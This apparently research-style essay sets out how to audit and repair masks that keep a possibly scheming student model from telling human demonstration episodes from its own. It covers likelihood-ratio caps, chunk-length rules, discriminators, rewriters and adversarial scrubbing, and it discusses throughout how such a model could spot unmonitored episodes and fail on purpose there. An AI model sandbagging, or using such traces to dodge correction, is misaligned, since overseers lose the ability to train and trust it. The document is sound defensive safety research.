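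The analogy doesn't extend to the guarantee. A statistical agency can prove that the limit holds against every attacker, including future ones, because it adds noise from a known distribution. Nobody knows the distribution of masked human episodes, so no such proof is possible for them.

### A cap on what the student may conclude

A likelihood ratio of 10 is hard to judge without knowing what fraction of episodes are human. *Prior-itizing Privacy* (Kazan and Reiter, 2023) makes a similar point about ε. Organisations have used or recommended values from 0.01 to 17.14, which correspond to likelihood ratios from 1.01 to about 28 million, and many find ε hard to interpret. The paper suggests that an agency first decide how confident an attacker may become, given the attacker's prior confidence, and then derive ε from that limit.

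In one of their illustrations, an agency would let an attacker's probability rise tenfold from 0.001 but by no more than a factor of 1.2 from 0.4. If the only secret is whether someone is in the data, the highest permitted likelihood ratio is the attacker's odds afterwards divided by the odds before. That ratio is about 10 for the rise from 0.001 to 0.01, but only about 1.4 for the rise from 0.4 to 0.48. The agency has to use the smaller ratio because it doesn't know which attacker it will face.

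An auditor is in a better position, because the developers set the base rate. At a base rate of 1%, the odds that an episode is the student's own start at 99 to 1. If the auditor tolerates at most 99.9% confidence, those odds may rise to 999 to 1, so the likelihood ratio may be at most 999/99, or about 10.

This rule comes closest to what developers care about, but it is sensitive to the base rate. If 10% of episodes are human, the same tolerance permits a ratio of 111. If only 0.1% are, the student's prior confidence that an episode is not human is already 99.9%, so the permitted ratio is 1 and the mask would have to be perfect. Kazan and Reiter note the same for privacy, where ε has to be zero if the limit equals the attacker's prior belief. At the 0.001% rate of Christiano's biased coin, no mask can meet a limit of 99.9%. The developers would have to use more human episodes or accept a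 higher limit on the student's confidence.

The student may also be wrong about the base rate. If it thinks only one episode in 10,000 is human, a ratio of 10 leaves it 99.999% sure that an episode is not human. The auditor can repeat the calculation with the lowest base rate the student might plausibly believe.

Kazan and Reiter's method uses no confidential data, so an agency can set its limit before it computes anything. Usefulness still influences the choice. In their example, a county wants to publish its number of infant deaths with less than a 10% chance that the noise puts the death rate on the wrong side of a health target. When the true rate is close to the target, only the most permissive limit they consider (ε of about 2.2) meets this requirement. Developers will also be tempted to choose a permissive limit if a strict one forces the mask to remove part of the demonstrators' judgement,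 so they should compare the options before they see any discriminator's score.

### The 2024 rule for chunk length

Roger and Greenblatt apply their limit to the length of the text that people write. In their procedure, developers may use human work on 1% of the tasks:

1. People solve half of that quota, 0.5% of the tasks, from start to finish, and the model trains on their answers.
2. The model answers a new task, and the developers cut its answer into chunks of k words.
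3. After each chunk, and also at the very start, a person writes the next k words as they would have continued.
4. The model trains on these human chunks, and steps 2 to 4 repeat until the quota runs out.
5. The model does the other 99% of tasks alone.

A student that recognises its own writing earlier in an answer cannot infer from it whether a person or the model is writing the current chunk, because in training people also continue answers that the model began. Only the current chunk can reveal its source, so k has to be small enough that the trained discriminators are never very confident about the source of any single chunk.

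The post suggests that chunks of around 200 words should be enough, at less than ten times the cost of complete human answers. This is a conjecture from 2024, made without an experiment, about larger models similar to the language models of that time. It also assumes a temperature of 1, at which the model picks each word with exactly the probability it assigns. At lower temperatures the model favours its most probable words, so its text becomes easier to recognise and k may have to be much smaller.

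The 200-word figure may not hold today. Two hundred English words come to roughly 270 tokens, and Sun and colleagues' classifiers needed only about 256 to tell chat models apart reliably. Those models had not trained on human chunks as a student does, and that training should make the student's writing more human. Still, developers should measure k for each new student and treat 200 as a starting point.

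The rule also addresses confident identifications, but "never" is too strict to satisfy. If the rare phrase appears in 1% of 1,000-word answers, it will appear in about 0.2% of 200-word chunks, and a student that sees it will be just as certain as it was with the full answer. Shorter chunks make the phrase rarer and leave the student less text in which to exploit it, but no practical k removes it. A usable rule would set a numerical threshold for "very confident" and allow a small fraction of chunks to exceed it.

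### What zero detections can prove

To apply a rule with an exception, the auditor has to put an upper limit on a rare event. Suppose a discriminator examines 3,000 model episodes and gives none of them a score above the cutoff for "confident". If the true share of such episodes were p, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)^3,000. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the auditor can state with 95% confidence that the share is below 0.1%. In general the limit is about 3/n. A few detections raise it, but not drastically:

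| Confident identifications in 3,000 episodes | 95% upper limit on the true share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.16% |
| 2 | 0.21% |
| 5 | 0.35% |

This test needs only model episodes, which the student can produce in large numbers without taking up anyone's time. They should come from 3,000 different tasks, because repeated attempts at one task are not independent. The auditor also has to fix the number of episodes in advance, because the limit no longer has 95% confidence if the auditor sees a detection and keeps collecting episodes until the limit looks acceptable.

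The limit applies only to the discriminator that produced the scores. A discriminator that never gives an episode more than a 60% probability of being model-written would pass every mask. To check for this, the auditor can plant a phrase at different rates in the two groups of the human-against-human comparison, for example in 5% of one group's episodes and 0.5% of the other's. The likelihood ratio is then 10, so a well-calibrated discriminator should give episodes containing the phrase about a 91% probability of coming from the first group.

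Several discriminators can share the same 3,000 episodes. If the mask has to pass all of them, adding discriminators does not raise the chance of passing a mask that exceeds the limit.

### A worked policy

The policy below caps the student's confidence but allows a small exception. Both the cap and the exception are tighter for a student stronger than the auditor's discriminators.

| Input | Value | Source |
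|---|---|---|
| Base rate of human episodes | 1% | The developers' plan |
| Highest tolerated confidence in "model" | 99.9% | Judgement |
| Likelihood-ratio cap | 999/99 ≈ 10 | Calculation |
| Model episodes that may exceed the cap | 0.1% | Judgement |
| Stricter cap for the auditor's discriminators | 5 | Judgement |
| Stricter exception for the auditor's discriminators | 0.01% | Judgement |
| Confidence level | 95% | Convention |
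| Model test episodes, none above the stricter cap | 30,000 | Calculation |

The tolerated confidence determines how many deliberate failures could occur before training removes the tendency. If Roger's "few" failures on human episodes means three, a student that cannot tell the sources apart fails about 300 times on its own episodes first, and one that waits for a likelihood ratio of 10 fails about 3,000 times. 3,000 failures may be acceptable for labelling software bugs, but probably not for code that controls the model's own security.

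The 0.1% of episodes above the cap may have no protection, which amounts to about 1,000 episodes over a million tasks. This is tolerable only under the post's assumption that no AI can cause a catastrophe in just a few actions.

The stricter values are the least certain part. Membership inference gives some idea of how much more a better attack can find. In *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy* (2023), attacks that used a model's gradients, the signals that adjust its weights in training, worked up to ten times more reliably than attacks that used only its prediction error, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Carlini and colleagues' attack detected about four times as many training examples as the best earlier one at 0.1% false positives, and about twenty times as many at 0.001%. Their attack appeared about a year and a half after Rezaei and Liu had called such attacks fundamentally impractical.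 A factor of ten is within this range, so the policy lowers the exception from 0.1% to 0.01%. But these are gaps between attacks on image classifiers, and nobody knows how far ahead of today's discriminators a future student will be. If stronger discriminators are still getting better results, or if developers plan to reuse the data for years, the margin should be larger.

The auditor halves the likelihood-ratio cap for a different reason, which is that a discriminator with little training data should estimate likelihood ratios conservatively. Suppose it trains on 500 episodes from each source, and the rare phrase appears in five model episodes and no human ones. Adding one to each count, a common correction for small samples, gives a likelihood ratio of 6. This is under a cap of 10, so the phrase would go unnoticed, but a cap of 5 makes it a confident identification, and the 30,000 test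 episodes will contain about 300 of them.

The auditor trains each discriminator on equal numbers of human and model episodes and checks its calibration. With this balance, a likelihood ratio of 5 corresponds to an 83% probability that the model wrote the episode. The mask passes if no discriminator assigns a probability above 83% to any of the 30,000 model episodes. A faint habit with an AUC of 0.60 would pass about four times in five, while one with an AUC of 0.62 would almost always fail. The auditor should report the AUC even if the mask passes, because a value of 0.60 shows a difference that a stronger student could exploit.

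More test episodes cannot make up for too few human training episodes. To justify a likelihood ratio of 5 for a trace found in 1% of model episodes, a discriminator that relies on counts needs about 500 human episodes without the trace, and for a trace in 0.1% of model episodes it needs about 5,000. With 1,000 human training episodes, it will miss any single trace that appears in fewer than about 0.5% of model episodes, even if the test includes millions of them. A student that later trains on 200,000 human episodes could learn to rely on traces 200 times rarer. A fine-tuned copy of the student may do better than the counts suggest, because it has already learned from earlier training which phrases people rarely write. The auditor can measure this by planting traces in 0.5%, 0.1% and 0.05% of episodes and reporting, alongside the 0.01% limit, the rarest trace that the copy detects.

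## What to do when the data fail the test

Under the policy just described, the mask fails if there is even one confident identification among 30,000 model episodes. If a fine-tuned copy of the student makes 40, someone has to repair the mask or change the data, and each way of doing so has drawbacks.

| Option | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the known trace | Little per trace | Other traces remain |
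| Rewrite both sources with a third model | Computing time and some of the meaning | The rewriter breaks the work or adds traces |
| Ask people to work more like the model | New human episodes | People copy a harmful habit |
| Have people write shorter pieces | Much more human time per task | Rare giveaways remain |
| Drop the identified episodes | Lost human work | The remaining episodes no longer represent the tasks |

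### Removing one trace

If all 40 episodes contain a phrase that no demonstrator writes, the auditor can delete the phrase and run the discriminator again. If the discriminator's confidence disappears, the phrase was the trace it was detecting. The mask can't fix this by removing text from the human episodes, so either it has to insert the phrase there about as often as the student writes it, or the developers have to stop the student from writing it.

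When a repair removes one trace from the data, the discriminator can often use another. *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (2025) reports that removing the ten most useful features from a simple detector of machine text lowered its accuracy by only about 1%. The auditor should therefore retrain the discriminator after every repair and expect to make many.

The traces may also differ from one demonstrator to another. *Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models* (2025) used language models to disguise who had written a text, and found that this worked well for some authors and poorly for others. Results improved when the instructions named the features that most exposed each author. Recognising an author is a different task from telling people from a model, but an auditor should break the results down by demonstrator, since a good average can hide a few people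 whom the mask barely disguises.

### Rewriting both sources

A reader's comment on *An issue with training schemers with supervised fine-tuning* proposes having a third model rewrite both the human and the model episodes. The rewriter would keep the meaning but vary the wording somewhat at random, which could remove human quirks that the student can recognise but not produce. The comment also suggests occasionally replacing the student's text with the rewriter's version while the student works, so that the student could no longer identify its own episodes by how predictable their words are. But the rewriter would have to leave commands and file names unchanged.

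Rewriting can remove one trace and add another. In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025) ran machine-written Reddit comments through several rewriters and tried to tell the results from human comments. Their detectors included Binoculars, a ready-made detector based on token probabilities, and StyleDetect, which compares a text's writing style with 100 examples from the original model.

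| Rewriter | AUC of Binoculars | AUC of StyleDetect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o-mini, asked to paraphrase | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| DIPPER, a paraphrasing model | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| TinyStyler, which copies a given author's style | 0.92 | 0.87 |

TinyStyler hid the original style best but made the text much easier for Binoculars to detect. Only the machine text went through the rewriters here, so the traces they add would matter less if the human text went through them too.

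A mask also has to make human episodes look like the student's own, not just less human, because the student compares the two. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, using summaries by Gemini, Claude, Grok and GPT. They rewrote each model's summaries so that classifiers would attribute them to another of the four. Depending on the method, the classifiers stopped naming the true source in 61% to 86% of cases, but they named the intended model in only 20% to 61%. The best method was a small rewriter trained for the task. On news summaries, the classifiers named the intended model for 70% of its rewrites, but this fell to 41% when they could also answer "Gemma", the family the rewriter belongs to, and to 48% when they could answer "Qwen" instead. Many rewrites evidently resembled the work of open models more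 than the intended model's.

Success also varied with the target and the type of text. When the target was Claude, the same rewriter succeeded 70% of the time on news and 5% on scientific papers. This is a reason to test a rewriter with the actual student on every type of task, although the experiment did not disguise human writing.

Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer (2026) argue in *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* that texts rewritten separately can still share a consistent style. They cite an earlier result on unmodified Reddit comments, in which the chance of finding the author among an attacker's top eight guesses rose from 2% with one comment to 93% with 16. Their method generates several rewrites of each text and discards the half closest in style to the original. It then chooses among the rest so that two collections by the same person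 look less alike and more like other people's. They report that this makes accounts harder to link as the collections grow. For an episode, the equivalent would be to choose the rewrites of all its chunks together.

Rivera Soto and colleagues found the same weakness in their own, stronger rewriter, which made machine text imitate particular people. None of their detectors could reliably recognise rewritten text from one sample. On Reddit, they still could not with as many as 50 comments, but five blog posts were enough.

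Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting*, limit how much any one person's style affects the result. They reduce a student's forum post to a bulleted summary and a template of its structure. A language model then writes five new versions, each guided by posts from different students, and they keep the version closest to the average style. This made authors harder to identify, and the posts stayed useful for tasks such as measuring confusion. But rebuilding text from a summary suits forum posts better than command sequences, where every character counts.

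How much meaning survives depends on the rewriter. Rivera Soto and colleagues scored how close rewritten texts were in meaning to the originals, with 1 meaning identical. The average was 0.93 for GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases, 0.85 for their own rewriter and 0.78 for TinyStyler. Yuan and colleagues scored summaries for faithfulness to the original articles, and the scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.72 across methods. Such scores measure overall meaning, so an episode with one wrong file name could score highly and still be useless. For computer work, a better check is to rerun the masked commands and compare the results with those of the originals.

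### Changing how people work

Demonstrators can avoid some traces from the start, for example by using the student's comment format or its usual order of headings. Roger and Greenblatt also let them avoid kinds of reasoning that models imitate badly, but only if people are confident the change is harmless.

This limit rules out some effective disguises. If the student often says tests passed when it hasn't run them, demonstrators could remove a clear difference by doing the same, but that would teach the student to make false reports. Copying a habit that looks harmless can also carry a risk, because a person who stops explaining decisions to match the student may also stop noticing bad ones. If nobody can tell whether removing a difference would be harmless, the demonstrators should leave it in, and the developers should look for another repair.

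Shorter pieces give the student less evidence about who is writing. If a faint habit gives an AUC of 0.60 on a whole answer and evidence builds up evenly through the answer, the AUC on a quarter of it is about 0.55. So halving the AUC's distance from chance takes four times as many pieces. The total number of words people write stays about the same, but to continue a model's unfinished answer properly, they may have to solve the rest of the task each time and then keep only the first few words. Roger and Greenblatt estimated less than ten times the usual cost for pieces of around 200 words, so smaller pieces could cost much more.

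In the extreme case, people supply one word at a time. For answers of up to ten words, the post describes training ten models, one for each position. Each model learns from people's choices of the next word, given the words the earlier models wrote. Each human-written piece is then too short to recognise, and the post estimates at most about one intentional failure in 100,000 tasks. Long answers would need too many models. A reader also pointed out that shortening the human-written stretches weakens the guarantee that the student's behaviour matches the person's, which is a drawback even when human time is cheap.

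### Dropping the identified episodes

Dropping the human episodes that a discriminator recognises is quick, but it changes which tasks the human data cover. Suppose 300 of 1,000 human episodes involve hard tasks, and the discriminator recognises 40% of these and 5% of the rest, because people and models differ more when a task is hard. After the auditor drops the recognised episodes, 180 of the remaining 845 involve hard tasks, or 21% instead of 30%. If 1% of all episodes on hard tasks were human before, only about 0.6% are now. A student that worked this out could fail on purpose more safely on hard tasks. If the auditor dropped every human episode on some type of task, the student could infer from the task alone that no human data could correct it.

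Dropping episodes can also turn a fairly harmless trace into a dangerous one. Suppose people end 200 of their 1,000 episodes with a certain remark, and the model ends 1% of its own that way. The remark is then evidence for "human", so it gives a scheming student no confidence that an episode is its own. If the auditor drops all 200 human episodes, the remark becomes proof of "model", and the student can be certain that an episode is its own in the 1% that end with it. Keeping eight of the 200, chosen at random, would be better, because the remark would then appear in 8 of 808 human episodes, or about 1%, matching the model's rate. This still discards 192 episodes, which may be among the best if the people who write the remark are also the most careful.

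The auditor can replace the lost episodes by asking other people to attempt the same tasks, but this restores the balance only if the new episodes also pass. If some demonstrators are much harder to disguise than others, as the authorship results suggest, repeated replacement will remove those people and their judgement from the data.

Roger and Greenblatt considered a similar kind of selection, in which people write answers that a model should find easy to imitate and developers keep those it imitates well. They think a few rounds should be safe, because so little selection cannot favour harmful behaviour much. Simple arithmetic supports this, since a round that keeps a quarter of the answers can make any type of answer at most four times as common. But a harmful shortcut found in 1 answer in 1,000 could reach 4 in 1,000 after one round and 16 in 1,000 after two, if each round favoured it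 as strongly as possible.

### Training a rewriter against a discriminator

Developers can also automate the search for traces. They train a discriminator to separate rewritten human episodes from rewritten model episodes, then train the rewriter to make the discriminator fail. They repeat both steps until the discriminator scores at chance, and separately penalize the rewriter for changing the meaning. Text consists of separate words, so the discriminator's error signal can't easily flow back through it. Developers can instead generate several rewrites of each episode and train the rewriter to favor those the discriminator is least able to classify. Rivera Soto and colleagues trained their rewriter in a similar way, choosing the most human-looking of 20 rewrites.

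Once the rewriter has been trained to fool the discriminator, the discriminator can no longer serve as the auditor, because the rewriter may have succeeded by exploiting its weaknesses. Rivera Soto and colleagues saw this when they trained models to write text that would fool the detector FastDetectGPT. Its AUC fell from 0.65 to 0.35, which means that reversing its verdicts would have given 0.65 again. The AUC of StyleDetect, which was not used in that training, fell only from 0.97 to 0.96.

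In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a small neural network, the encoder, to turn each tweet into a list of numbers. A classifier used the numbers for the main task, predicting either whether the tweet was positive or whether it mentioned another user. At the same time, an adversary tried to predict the author's race, gender or age from the same numbers, and the encoder was trained to make it fail. Each attribute had two equally common values, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

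The adversary's accuracy fell to around 50% in every case. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, with the same architecture as the adversary, on the same data.

| Main task | Attribute | Fresh classifier, encoder trained without an adversary | Fresh classifier, encoder trained with an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions a user | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
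| Mentions a user | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions a user | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversarial training had removed some of the information, but very little for gender and age. On 166,000 new tweets, the fresh classifier was more accurate in the first case, at 59.7% instead of 56.0%. Fresh classifiers also recovered the attributes from the encoder's own training tweets, with accuracies between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the encoder had not simply memorised how to clean those tweets.

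One likely reason for the gap is that the adversary was trained while the encoder kept changing, whereas the fresh classifier was trained on a finished encoder. Elazar and Goldberg also found rarer words in the tweets whose authors' race remained easiest to identify. They suggest that these words appeared too seldom in training for the encoder to learn to remove the information in them. A rewriter could miss rare giveaways in human episodes for the same reason.

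Stronger adversaries helped only partly. The standard adversary had 300 hidden units. For race, in the positive-or-negative task, none of the larger adversaries, with 500 to 8,000 units, lowered the fresh classifier's accuracy below 56.0%. The best size for gender was 8,000 units, which lowered accuracy to 55.4%, and the best for age was 500, which lowered it to 54.3%. Training against five adversaries at once gave 54.8% for race, 54.1% for gender and 55.7% for age. With ten, the network could no longer learn the main task. Making the adversaries both larger and more numerous brought no further improvement.

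These experiments tested an encoder's numerical output rather than rewritten text, and used much smaller networks than today's, so they don't predict how much information a rewriter would leave behind. But they show that an adversary can perform at chance even when an identical classifier, trained from scratch, can still find the information. Nothing about masking seems to rule this out.

Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, claim much better removal. Their method, Adversarial Scrubber, adds a network between the encoder and the adversary and trains it to make the adversary as uncertain as possible. They tested the result with a fresh classifier. On one collection of tweets, its F1 score fell from 68.6 to 48.6 for gender and from 59.0 to 50.5 for age, where 50 is chance. On another collection, it fell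 from 81.7 to 58.2 for race, so some information remained.

Scrubbing removed gender and age information more thoroughly than Elazar and Goldberg's 2018 method, but race information less thoroughly. After scrubbing, a fresh classifier's accuracy was 0.8 points above chance for gender, compared with 4.1 for the 2018 method, and 4.7 points above chance for age, compared with 5.7. For race it was 8.2 points above chance, compared with 4.8, although the newer, stronger encoder started with about twice as much information to remove.

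Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also prove that their method leaks nothing under certain conditions, one of which is that the adversary is already the best possible discriminator. An auditor can't assume this. The researchers tested the method with only one kind of fresh classifier, a small neural network with a software library's default settings. That may have missed some remaining information, since Akbari and colleagues tried several kinds and recovered attributes that earlier erasers had left in embeddings.

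One part of the training in the Scrubber paper penalised the adversary's confidence in the right answer. When an attribute had only two values, as with "human" and "model", the network learned to make the adversary choose the wrong one, and a fresh classifier could still recover the attribute. A rewriter should therefore aim to bring the discriminator's accuracy to 50%, not as low as possible.

### Attackers that train on disguised text

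Zhai, Rusert and colleagues (2022) tested this on real text in *A Girl Has A Name, And It's ... Adversarial Authorship Attribution for Deobfuscation*. They trained a classifier to identify which of 15 bloggers wrote a post, and it was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 6.7% for guessing. They then disguised the posts with two programs. DS-PAN simplifies sentences by fixed rules, while Mutant-X keeps changing a text until a classifier of the same kind has trouble identifying the author.

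| Classifier trained on | Accuracy on DS-PAN posts | Accuracy on Mutant-X posts |
|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 50.7% | 44.3% |
| Posts disguised by either program | 63.9% | 69.0% |
| Posts disguised by the same program | 68.6% | 75.7% |

After retraining, the classifier's accuracy on posts disguised by Mutant-X was within one point of its accuracy on undisguised posts, although Mutant-X had looked like the better disguise before. Both programs also changed the text a good deal. The disguised posts averaged 0.38 and 0.46 on METEOR, which measures overlap with the original wording and gives close to identical text a score of about 1.

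These programs are older than today's language models, and their task was to tell people apart, but the comparison still matters for masking because a student will train on the masked episodes. Yuan and colleagues used separate documents for the rewriter and the final classifiers, and did not use the classifiers' outputs to train the rewriter. But they trained those classifiers only on unmodified summaries. Their results therefore show how much a rewriter can reduce the performance of classifiers that were not trained on its output, and retraining might recover much of that performance. Sun and colleagues did train their classifiers on paraphrases, and those classifiers lost only a few points.

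### A procedure for repair and re-audit

An auditor can combine these lessons in the following procedure:

1. Before any repair, fix the threshold, the number of attempts (three, for example) and the smallest acceptable usefulness of the masked episodes.
2. Divide the human episodes into one repair set and one audit set per attempt, with different demonstrators and tasks in each. The people who repair the mask see only the repair set.
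3. Repair the mask with any discriminators that help, including one trained against the rewriter. Then make no further changes to it.
4. Mask the next audit set and collect new model episodes. Train new discriminators on part of this data and test them on the rest. They should include a fresh copy of the student and at least one type of classifier that the repair did not use.
5. If the mask passes, accept it for this student. If it fails, add the audit set and its discriminators to the repair material and start the next attempt.
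6. After the last failed attempt, stop trying to repair this mask.

The audit needs fresh episodes because a mask can fit the ones used to repair it. Elazar and Goldberg's higher figure on new tweets is an example. Once an audit finds a trace, its episodes are no longer fresh, because the next repair will target that trace in them.

The number of attempts has to be fixed because even a bad mask will sometimes pass. If a mask just over the limit has a 5% chance of passing each audit, it has a 14% chance of passing at least one of three and a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. To keep the overall chance at 5% with three attempts, each audit needs a confidence level of about 98.3%. For the earlier policy, this raises the number of model test episodes from 30,000 to about 41,000.

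Most of the effort goes into collecting human episodes. At an hour per episode, 1,000 for repair and 1,000 for each of three audits would take one person about two years of full-time work. The developers can reuse much of this work for training. Once a mask passes, they can apply it to all the original episodes and train the student on the results, as long as the student never sees the audit's labels.

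Each round also needs to test whether the masked demonstrations are still useful, because the repairs may gradually remove what the demonstrations were meant to teach. One possible rule is that the data pass if a reviewer compares the original and masked versions of 300 episodes and finds no changed decisions. The auditor can then say with 95% confidence that the mask changes a decision in fewer than about 1% of episodes.

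The auditor may also stop before the last attempt if each repair brings the repair discriminators down to chance but new audit discriminators score as well as before. That pattern means the mask is only learning to defeat particular discriminators. The developers could then switch to shorter human-written pieces or use the demonstrations only for tasks with very short answers. Lowering the threshold at this point would defeat the purpose of setting it in advance.

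A stronger student requires a new audit, with another unused set of human episodes. Any new repair should start from the unmasked originals, because each successive rewrite loses more of the meaning. In Rivera Soto and colleagues' experiments, the similarity of rewritten Reddit comments to the originals fell from 0.93 after one pass to 0.88 after three.
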